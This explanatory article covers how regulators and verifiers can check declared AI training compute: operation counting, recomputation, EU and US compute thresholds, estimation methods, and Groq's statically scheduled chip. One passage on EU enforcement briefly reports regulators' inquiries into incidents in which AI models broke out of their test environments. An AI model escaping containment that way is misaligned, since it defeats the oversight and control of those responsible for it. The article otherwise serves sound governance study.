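# Verifying the Computation Performed by AI Accelerators for Compute Reporting

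## What a compute report claims and what a verifier has to check

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce it, and lawmakers use it as a rough sign of how capable the model may be. Above a set amount, called the compute threshold, the developer has legal duties such as reporting the model to a regulator. The developer supplies the compute figure in that report. The finished model contains no record of the figure, and nobody outside the company observed the training, so an outsider needs another way to check a claim that a model took, for example, 3 × 10²³ operations to train.

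The operator runs the chips and declares what they did, and the verifier is an outside party that checks the declaration. On most chips, a program's running time varies slightly from run to run. On a few, the compiler (the software that translates a program into the chip's own instructions) fixes the running time in advance, to the exact clock cycle. If a declared job on such a chip must take a known number of cycles, the verifier can count the cycles and compare. Whether this simple test is useful depends on what the report claims, and therefore on what counts as an operation.

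### Counting operations

An accelerator is a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers that the chip stores to a limited number of digits. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Technical papers often write "FLOPs" for both the count and the rate, so readers have to check which one applies.

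Most of the operations in training come from multiplying matrices, and a small case shows how to count them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7&8\\9&10\\11&12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}58&64\\139&154\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left entry is 1·7 + 2·9 + 3·11 = 58, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The product has four entries, so it takes 12 multiplications and 8 additions, or 20 operations. Multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix takes mkn multiplications and m(k−1)n additions. Practitioners round the total up to 2mkn, which would be 24 here. With k = 4,096, an ordinary size in a language model, the rounding adds only about one part in 8,000. The count depends only on the shapes of the matrices, so someone who knows a model's design and the amount of training data can work out most of its training compute on paper.

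The figure can also be calculated from the hardware. Each accelerator has a peak rate, which for Nvidia's A100 GPU is 312 trillion FLOP/s. Real jobs run below the peak because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report how much compute each customer uses, and calculates it by multiplying peak rate, utilisation, active seconds and number of accelerators. A thousand A100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. At 50%, they perform 4.0 × 10²³, a quarter more. An inspector can count the chips and look up their peak rate, and may be able to check how long they ran. Utilisation is harder to check because it normally comes from the operator's own measurements.

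A reported amount of computation can mean either the arithmetic that training requires or all the arithmetic the chips perform, including repeated work. A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes an output. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each of the model's weights (its trainable numbers), which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all can take more memory than the chips have, so engineers often discard some and compute them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the arithmetic by about a third, from three units to four, for the same trained model.

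For this reason, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model operations, which the forward and backward pass require on any machine, from hardware operations, which the chips actually execute. On 512 A100s, one training step of a trillion-parameter model took 94.4 seconds when the chips repeated the full forward pass, and 71.5 seconds under an improved method that repeated only a small part of it. The faster version used 56.3% of the chips' peak throughput by model operations and 57.0% by hardware operations. The same figures imply about 43% by model operations for the slower version, although its chips did arithmetic at nearly the same rate, because more of that arithmetic was recomputation. A verifier who measures how hard the chips are working is measuring hardware operations. If the report states model operations, the two numbers can differ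 by a third without anyone lying. Recomputation is still being studied on newer chips. *State-Aware Activation Recomputation with Replay Contracts and Selective Preservation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines which results an H100, a later Nvidia GPU, should keep and which it should recompute.

### Why the same program can take different times

Before a program can add two numbers stored in memory, the chip must fetch them. Chip designs differ most in how long this takes.

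Groq built a chip without caches (small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data) or arbiters (circuits that decide which of several competing requests goes first). Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Think Fast*, describe how every instruction on the chip has a delay that the compiler can look up. A value read from memory moves across the chip at one position per clock cycle. Suppose a read takes 5 cycles and the adder is 10 positions away. The value reaches the adder 16 cycles after the read began: 5 for the read, 1 to get onto the moving stream, and 10 to cross the chip. The compiler schedules the addition for exactly that cycle. If the second number is one position farther from the adder, the compiler starts its read one cycle earlier. A plan like this, which sets what each unit does in each cycle before the program runs, is called a static schedule.

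The parts of such a chip do not wait for one another. If the plan is wrong by a single cycle, the adder takes in whatever data is passing and the program silently produces a wrong answer. In return, the chip's timing is predictable. *TauLang* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler for chips of this type. One run of each test program was enough to get its exact cycle count, because an instruction's delay does not depend on the numbers it handles. The researchers ran the tests on a simulator rather than on Groq's chips, and checked the simulator's timing against their own circuit-level model.

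A GPU has caches, so the same read can take very different times. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) timed reads on Nvidia's H800 in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*. A value took 33 cycles to arrive from the nearest cache and 656 from main memory. From the larger second cache it took between about 265 and 502 cycles, because that cache has two halves and one is further away. Where a given read falls in this twentyfold range depends on what the chip did just before, what else is running, and which part of the chip received the work. The hardware handles this variation through dynamic scheduling, which delays an addition until both numbers have arrived and does other work in the meantime. The sum is correct however long the reads take, but nobody can determine its timing from the program.

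Much of this averages out over a long job, though not reliably. In *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, Manjunath and Ramachandra (2026) launched one memory test ten times on the same chip. Eight launches agreed to within 0.6%. One was up to 8% slower, and another ran at roughly half speed throughout. The clock was steady in both cases, and they could not explain either slowdown. A verifier who had timed only the half-speed launch would have estimated the job at about twice its actual size.

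### Same time and same result

A program has timing determinism if it takes the same number of clock cycles on every run, and numerical determinism if its results are bit-for-bit identical on every run. Neither property implies the other, so it is a mistake in this subject to call both "deterministic", as people often do.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 1.6 billion parameters, trained so that anyone can replay a training step from its recorded starting point and get exactly the published bits. The replay works on Nvidia GPUs, Apple's chips and two families of ordinary processor. These machines differ enormously in speed and most have caches, so the time a replay takes varies even though the result is the same on all of them.

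A program can take exactly the same time on every run and still produce different results. Training programs use random numbers, for instance to decide the order in which the model sees its data. If a program on a statically scheduled chip picks a new random seed each time it starts, every run ends with different weights, but all runs last equally long because each instruction still takes a fixed number of cycles. The running time also stays the same if someone swaps the training text for another of equal length, so it doesn't show which data the program used.

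Fixed timing is easy to confuse with fixed results because, for the same inputs, a static schedule also fixes the order in which the chip adds numbers. A change in that order is a common reason for results to differ in their last digits. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) tried Groq's chip for this consistency. On that hardware the two properties tend to occur together, but a verifier would use fixed timing to compare cycle counts and fixed results to compare outputs.

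### Four questions for the verifier

An operator might declare that a thousand A100s ran a certain training program for 30 days, that the job took 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and that the chips did nothing else. A verifier has to check four separate claims, each of which can be false while the others are true.

| Question | How the declaration could be false |
|---|---|
| How long did the job run? | It ran for 40 days, and the operator's log begins ten days late. |
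| Which program ran? | The chips were busy for 30 days with another model, or with the declared model on other data. |
| How many operations did it perform? | The operator left a stage of training out of the sum, or wrote 40% utilisation where it was 50%. |
| Did other work run undeclared? | Every statement about the job is true, and a second training run used spare capacity or chips the verifier has never seen. |

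Answering some of these questions helps answer others. A verifier who is sure of the program, including its data and the number of steps, can compute the model operations by the 2mkn rule and hardly needs the operator's figure. For a given set of chips, the duration alone sets an upper limit on operations. A thousand A100s running at peak speed for 30 days would perform about 8.1 × 10²³. This limit depends on the number format, which the operator chooses. Luo and colleagues found that 8-bit arithmetic ran at nearly twice the speed of 16-bit on the newer Hopper chips.

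Verifying the declared job does not rule out undeclared work, however certain the result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking that declared uses are accurate from checking that there are no undeclared ones. They divide the second task into detecting unreported work in known data centres and detecting work in hidden ones. They group duration, program and operation count together under accurate declarations. For chips with predictable timing, it is useful to distinguish these, because a clock might verify how long a job ran but not which program ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the declared work ran and examines how much more work could be done without changing the electricity reading. It notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm the declared work.

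### Regulators, rival states and the origin of the problem

How strong the evidence must be depends on who the verifier is. A domestic regulator can demand records from a company under its jurisdiction, send inspectors and impose fines. The company usually bought its chips from a supplier with little reason to help it cheat. A state verifying a rival's compute has few of these advantages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a case in which the United States and China each want to know whether the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. The operator may then be a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings, has experts who could tamper with them, and will not show the foreign verifier its models or data. Scher and Thiergart expect many of the same methods to work in both settings. That seems right, but the evidence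 those methods produce may not convince both verifiers. For example, a signed message from a chip about the program loaded on it may satisfy a regulator but mean little to a rival who suspects that somebody has extracted the signing key.

The research question in its current form dates from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. Total training compute is first on its list of properties that a verifier could check. The design has three parts. First, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments. Second, the operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and the verifier replays selected stretches to check whether they lead to the fingerprinted weights. Third, governments track chips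 from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up a secret stock. Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Shavit estimates that, with ten million chips in the world, about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. This would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs. The estimate is for a run that goes on to twice the forbidden size. It also assumes a replay method that an operator cannot fool, and Shavit left finding one as an open problem. The scheme identifies a program by the weights it produces and does not rely on how long the computation takes.

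Researchers have since studied the parts separately. *OVIG* (2026) covers replaying a declared training run and allows for slight differences between honest runs on different kinds of hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to detect undeclared work in a known data centre by recording a fingerprint of all traffic in and out, and leaves hidden chips to other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looks for undeclared training with a sensor around the power cable. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists replaying training segments and counting operations with a secure processor beside the chip as separate proposals that rely on different hardware.

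## The EU threshold and the arithmetic behind a compute report

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches legal duties to a compute figure that developers calculate themselves. The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The model is then classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

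A provider may argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses no systemic risk. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, may also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its provider must keep technical documentation about it. The job from the previous section, a thousand A100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, would exceed this threshold but stay far below 10²⁵.

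### When a provider has to notify

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission. This period starts when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. Providers reserve chips and plan their budgets well ahead, so the European Commission (2025) expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, and otherwise keep counting during the run and for as long as they develop the model. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations at first and later received 1.5 × 10²⁴ of further training would cross the threshold during the later training.

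The notification contains the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Early notification gives the regulator time to prepare but makes the figure a forecast. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers are sure enough of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final run begins. They recommend a second, more detailed submission when training ends. A verifier would need the figure from that submission, because before the run there is no chip activity to check a forecast against.

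A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

### What counts towards the total

Under the general rule, providers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), and the training of any earlier model whose weights became part of the new one.

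The computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. In the European Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for generating all 100. If the model generates its own samples, each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. For samples of equal length, the ratio of generation to training is therefore 200 to 60, so generation accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language models also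 increasingly learn from their own output.

The computation in an abandoned run counts toward the total if the developer starts the final run from its weights, because it contributed to the model's abilities. Experiments that only gave the engineers information don't count, and neither do attempts to generate synthetic data if the developer discarded the results.

The European Commission also leaves out safety tests, the training of auxiliary models that score answers during training, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation). It excludes recomputation too, so the EU figure is close to a count of model operations. A verifier who measures the chips directly will find more computation than the EU figure includes, and part of the excess may be experiments or tests that ran on the same machines.

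### Two ways to calculate the figure

Providers may use any method, and the guidelines describe two. The hardware method is the multiplication from the previous section, with N chips running for L seconds at peak rate H and utilisation U:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. The provider must use the peak rate for the number format in use, although each operation counts as one operation in any format.

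The parameter method ignores the chips. It needs only P, the number of parameters (nearly all of them weights), and D, the number of tokens in the training data:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

The factor of six follows from the counting rule for matrices. For each token, the forward pass multiplies every weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic, so it adds four operations per weight.

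This formula has two weak points. The first is which parameters to count. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and Erben and colleagues count only these active ones. By their method, training a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

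The formula also omits attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with others in the same text. The computation attention requires per token grows with the length of the text. A footnote in the guidelines lets providers ignore it if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Every language model passes this test, because language models have billions of parameters and one twelfth of a 100,000-token input is only about 8,300. The research paper that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is usually in the thousands. A model trained mainly on very long texts can fail that test.

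### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It isn't a mixture of experts, so all the parameters are active. The parameter method gives

$$6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

or nearly four times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that includes attention, and get 4.06 × 10²⁵. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

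The hardware method starts with the chips, which were 16,384 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they could perform 1.62 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ at 40% utilisation. At the lower rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. The figures are consistent, but this is not yet a check, because the 68 days were calculated from the parameter method's total. A verifier would start from the time the chips actually ran.

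Language-model training usually reaches between 20% and 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues. Over that range, the same cluster gives very different answers:

| Utilisation | Operations in 68 days | Days needed for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 136 |
| 30% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 90 |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 68 |
| 50% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 54 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 45 |

An error of one day in the duration changes the total by 1.5%. Hardware failures also have little effect. They occurred about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilisation at about 1%. Not knowing the utilisation leaves a threefold range in the total, so it is the hardware input a verifier most needs.

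Whether Llama 3.1 crosses the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't depend on its exact utilisation, because a 68-day run on this cluster stays under the threshold only if utilisation is below about 11%, which would be very wasteful. For a 25-day run, the answer does depend on utilisation. The run would perform 7 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% utilisation and 1.4 × 10²⁵ at 40%, and it would reach the threshold at about 29%.

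One of the European Commission's own examples suggests that assuming a utilisation rate can make an estimate badly wrong. The Commission takes an unnamed language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, assumes 50% utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The parameter method gives that total only if the model trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the chips ran well below half their peak, or that the recorded hours included other work.

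### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and they cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. They propose that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is about 1.18, so each is within about 20% of it. This reduces the effect of the choice of method but does not correct an error that both estimates share.

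If providers had to use a single method, Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware one. It works for any training technique and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or dataset size, which companies guard more closely than utilisation. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the research organisation builds its database of models, Epoch instead counts operations from the model's design and data wherever it can, because hardware estimates usually need more assumptions. Each preference suits the information available, since Epoch works mostly from published papers, which often leave utilisation out, while a regulator can ask the provider for the logs.

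Instead of adopting dual reporting, the Commission lets the provider choose, as long as the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 2.3 × 10²⁵ may therefore represent anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵, so the second significant figure means little. The margin also covers a provider who mistakenly counts recomputation, since even a full repeat of the forward pass makes up only a quarter of the reported figure.

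Two estimates of the same run can both be within the 30% margin only if the larger is no more than 1.86 times the smaller (1.3 divided by 0.7), so if they differ by a factor of two, at least one is outside it. Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible enough to be evidence of a breach. That threshold seems too lenient for a rule with this margin, though regulators would have good reason to ask questions before accusing anyone of fraud.

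### American thresholds

American rules have mostly set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As Erben and colleagues note, it also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

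State laws have kept the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts compute from later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward the total. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but the law does not require them to report a compute total. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold, but the act covered only models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial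 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Llama 3.1 405B is below this threshold. Its cluster would have needed to run for about 179 days at 40% utilisation to reach it. The American texts also count integer operations, which Article 51 does not mention, so a developer who did much of the training in integer formats might owe a report under the American definition but not under Article 51.

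### Whether compute is a good trigger

Compute appeals to regulators largely because it can be estimated before there is a model to test. It also gives some indication of how well a model will perform. Across 231 language models cited by Erben and colleagues, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. Because performing 10²⁵ operations is expensive, the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

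As algorithms improve, developers can get the same performance from less computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold every year or so, but Erben and colleagues argue for raising it to 10²⁶. They think a threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and that developers have tended to use the computation they save through better algorithms to train still larger models. They also doubt that a regulator could examine every model above 10²⁵. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed that threshold, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

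The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by the Parliament and Council, and governments have pressed it to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed itself by the following April, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find every model with a given dangerous ability, a higher threshold would miss more of them. Erben and colleagues would have the Commission use its power to designate such models individually.

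A harder objection is that work done after the main training run can improve a model's answers while adding little or nothing to the training total. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Some models also do long calculations each time they answer a question. This computation happens after release, so the training total excludes it, however much it improves the answers.

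The EU total does include a provider's own fine-tuning, and such methods have so far worked best on models that already had a great deal of training. But the share of compute used after the main training run is changing. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 took about 1% of the compute of the main run, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, used about 20% of its training compute after the main run. They concede that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them with little extra compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. Even then, a compute report would help a regulator decide which companies to examine first, but it would be a poor reason to ignore the others.

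Distillation creates a different kind of gap, which even perfect verification of the compute figure would not reveal. A company could train a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, keep it in-house, and release a smaller model that learned from it using 5 × 10²⁴. The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model could stay under the threshold while keeping much of the parent's ability. The company would have to count the operations used to generate private data with the parent, and the Commission could still designate the smaller model.

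### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these powers.

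The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has also opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A whistleblower may be the most likely source of evidence about a training run that a company never declared.

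The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes one set about safety and security and another, to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. In November, the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings over those incidents might follow within weeks. None of these accounts mentions a dispute over a compute total.

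The Commission could work from providers' own documentation. The Act requires providers to record the computation used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption, and the guidelines ask them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty of their compute estimate. Neither text requires an outside measurement or a cryptographic proof of the total.

These rules require only modest precision, far less than an exact count of clock cycles would give. An estimate with a 30% margin leaves it unclear whether a model is over the threshold only if the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. If a verifier is sure of the chips, the duration and the number format, and the provider has declared 40% utilisation, the report is within that margin as long as the true utilisation is between 28% and 52%.

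Dishonest inputs are a bigger problem than imprecise ones. Erben and colleagues point out that comparing a provider's estimates with one another cannot reliably expose fraud. If Meta had wanted to halve its figure for Llama 3.1, it could have declared 7.8 trillion tokens and 20% utilisation, and both methods would have given 1.9 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues suggest adding a third estimate based on electricity use, although power readings also have limits as a measure of arithmetic. They also suggest asking the cloud companies that rent out chips, which keep billing records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their clusters or belong to the same company as the cloud provider. Even accurate billing records for the Llama 3.1 run would establish only that the chips performed at most 9.5 × 10²⁵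 operations, which is consistent with both the true figure and the false one.

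## Groq's chip, whose compiler fixes every clock cycle

In 2020 Groq presented the Tensor Streaming Processor, or TSP (a tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix), which it later sold as the Language Processing Unit, or LPU. Anyone who has the compiled program can calculate the chip's utilisation before the program runs. On most chips, an outsider has to rely on the operator's measurements after the program has run.

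### A chip divided by function

A conventional multicore chip repeats the same core across its surface. Each core fetches instructions, reads memory, does arithmetic and exchanges data with the others. In Groq's chip, Abts and colleagues separated these functions into vertical strips called slices. Memory slices only read and write. Matrix slices multiply matrices, vector slices do simpler arithmetic such as addition, and switch slices rearrange data. The vector unit is in the middle of the chip, with 44 memory slices on each side and the matrix units at the outer edges.

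Data cross the chip horizontally in vectors of up to 320 numbers, on 64 streams, 32 running east and 32 running west. Every stream advances one position per clock cycle. A vector keeps moving until a slice overwrites it with a result or it runs off the edge of the chip. The hardware keeps no record of where a vector came from or where it should go.

The instructions come from 144 queues, and the compiler decides what each queue issues in every cycle. It controls the timing mainly with the no-operation instruction, or NOP, which makes a queue do nothing for a stated number of cycles. If a memory slice has to start its second read 12 cycles after its first, the compiler puts a NOP of the right length between them. One NOP can last up to about 65 microseconds on a 1 GHz clock, and Abts and colleagues think it is probably the chip's most common instruction. An empty queue would disrupt the planned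 timing, so the compiler also schedules instruction fetches. The queues need to synchronise only once, at the start, when a signal from one queue releases all the others, which takes 35 cycles.

The chip also omits two features that would let the data affect the timing. The first is control flow, in which a program chooses its next instruction based on an earlier result. *ADSEQ* (2025), which used the chip to benchmark simulations of brain-like networks, describes it as having none. The second is skipping multiplications by zero, which some accelerators do to save time. Abts and colleagues left this out because it would make running time and power depend on how many zeros the data contained.

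### The timing rule

In 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote the condition for a correct schedule as a single equation. P is the instruction that produces a value, and C is the one that consumes it:

$$t_P + f + 1 + \delta = t_C + s$$

The left side is the cycle in which the value arrives. P starts at its issue time, t_P, and needs f cycles to put its result on a stream. The value then takes one more cycle, plus δ cycles to travel δ positions to the consumer. The right side is the cycle in which C takes in its operand, s cycles after its issue time, t_C. Both f and s are fixed for each instruction, so the compiler chooses only the issue times and the positions.

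To compute c = a + b, the chip needs two reads, an addition and a write. Suppose that a read takes 5 cycles, that a is 11 positions from the adder and b is 10, and that the addition takes in its operands 2 cycles after it starts. It puts the sum on a stream after 4 cycles, and the sum travels 6 positions to a memory slice, where the write takes it in 1 cycle after starting. If the compiler sets the addition for cycle 100, the rule determines the rest:

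| Instruction | Issue cycle | Timing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a | 85 | 85 + 5 + 1 + 11 = 100 + 2 |
| Read b | 86 | 86 + 5 + 1 + 10 = 100 + 2 |
| Add | 100 | takes in both numbers in cycle 102 |
| Write c | 110 | 100 + 4 + 1 + 6 = 110 + 1 |

The last instruction starts 25 cycles after the first, and nobody has to run the program to find this out.

If the read of a starts in cycle 86 instead of 85, a arrives in cycle 103, after the adder has taken in whatever was on that stream in cycle 102. With longer lists of numbers, the adder pairs each value with the wrong one. Adding (1, 2, 3) to (10, 20, 30) should give (11, 22, 33), but if the first list is a cycle late, the first sum contains a stray value and the next two are 1 + 20 = 21 and 2 + 30 = 32. The write still happens in the planned cycle, so the faulty program finishes exactly on time.

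The hardware gives no warning of this. It also gives none if two instructions put values in the same place on a stream in the same cycle, or if two accesses reach one memory bank at the same time. The compiler has to rule out all of these errors beforehand. Yang and colleagues' compiler, TauLang, rejects some faulty timings before it searches for a schedule. Their simulator, unlike the real chip, stops at any violation.

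Many different schedules satisfy the rule for the same arithmetic, and they can differ a lot in length. Yang and colleagues compiled ten small programs, at three sizes each, using two methods. The first placed the data in memory and then chose the timing, while the second decided both together. The second method's schedules were 1.4 times faster on average and up to 2.2 times faster. In a robot-control program that computes 50 actions in 10 steps each, changing two numbers in the source code cut the total from 4,260 cycles to 3,762. Yang and colleagues also cite Groq's work on the language model Llama-2 70B, which Groq first ran at 100 tokens per second. Its engineers reached 300 on the same hardware after three months of improving the schedules by hand.

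Each compiled program therefore has its own fixed running time, which somebody who knows only the model and the amount of data cannot derive. The next section discusses what a verifier can conclude from measuring that time.

### From a schedule to an operation count

The TSP does most of its arithmetic in four square arrays, each with 320 × 320 multiply-accumulate units. Such a unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per cycle. At the chip's normal clock speed of 900 MHz, the peak rate for 8-bit numbers is

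$$4 \times 320 \times 320 \times 2 \times (9\times10^{8}) \approx 7.37\times10^{14}$$

or about 737 trillion operations per second.

For 16-bit numbers the arrays work in pairs, and each pair handles only a 160 × 320 block of weights. The chip then performs 204,800 operations per cycle instead of 819,200, or about 184 trillion per second. Groq's (2024) product brief lists slightly higher figures, 750 and 188 trillion, which may include the vector unit. The ALCF, a US computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory that has Groq hardware, gives the same two figures in its user guide.

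The 8-bit arithmetic, though four times as fast, might not count towards the EU threshold because it uses integers, which Article 51 of the AI Act does not mention.

The peak rate is an upper limit, and the schedule shows how much of it a program uses, because it lists the cycles in which each array has work. Groq tested the chip on 16-bit multiplications of a 2,304 × 4,096 matrix by matrices with 4,096 rows and between 1,376 and 3,500 columns. When the second matrix has 3,500 columns, the compiler has to cut it into 286 blocks of 160 × 320, arranged 26 down and 11 across. Each of the 2,304 rows of the first matrix passes through every block, which makes 658,944 passes. The chip does two passes per cycle, so the arrays are busy for 329,472 cycles, or 366 microseconds.

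The multiplication takes 6.61 × 10¹⁰ operations by the 2mkn rule. The arrays could perform about 2% more, 6.75 × 10¹⁰, in their 329,472 busy cycles, and the difference arises because the blocks at the edges are only partly full. Utilisation would be 81% if the whole program lasted 400,000 cycles, including the time to load the first weights and store the last results.

The narrowest matrix fits the blocks less well, because its 1,376 columns need five blocks across but fill only 4.3 of them. Even a schedule with no idle cycles would therefore reach only 85% utilisation. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) reports utilisation of at least 80% across the whole range, which agrees with this calculation.

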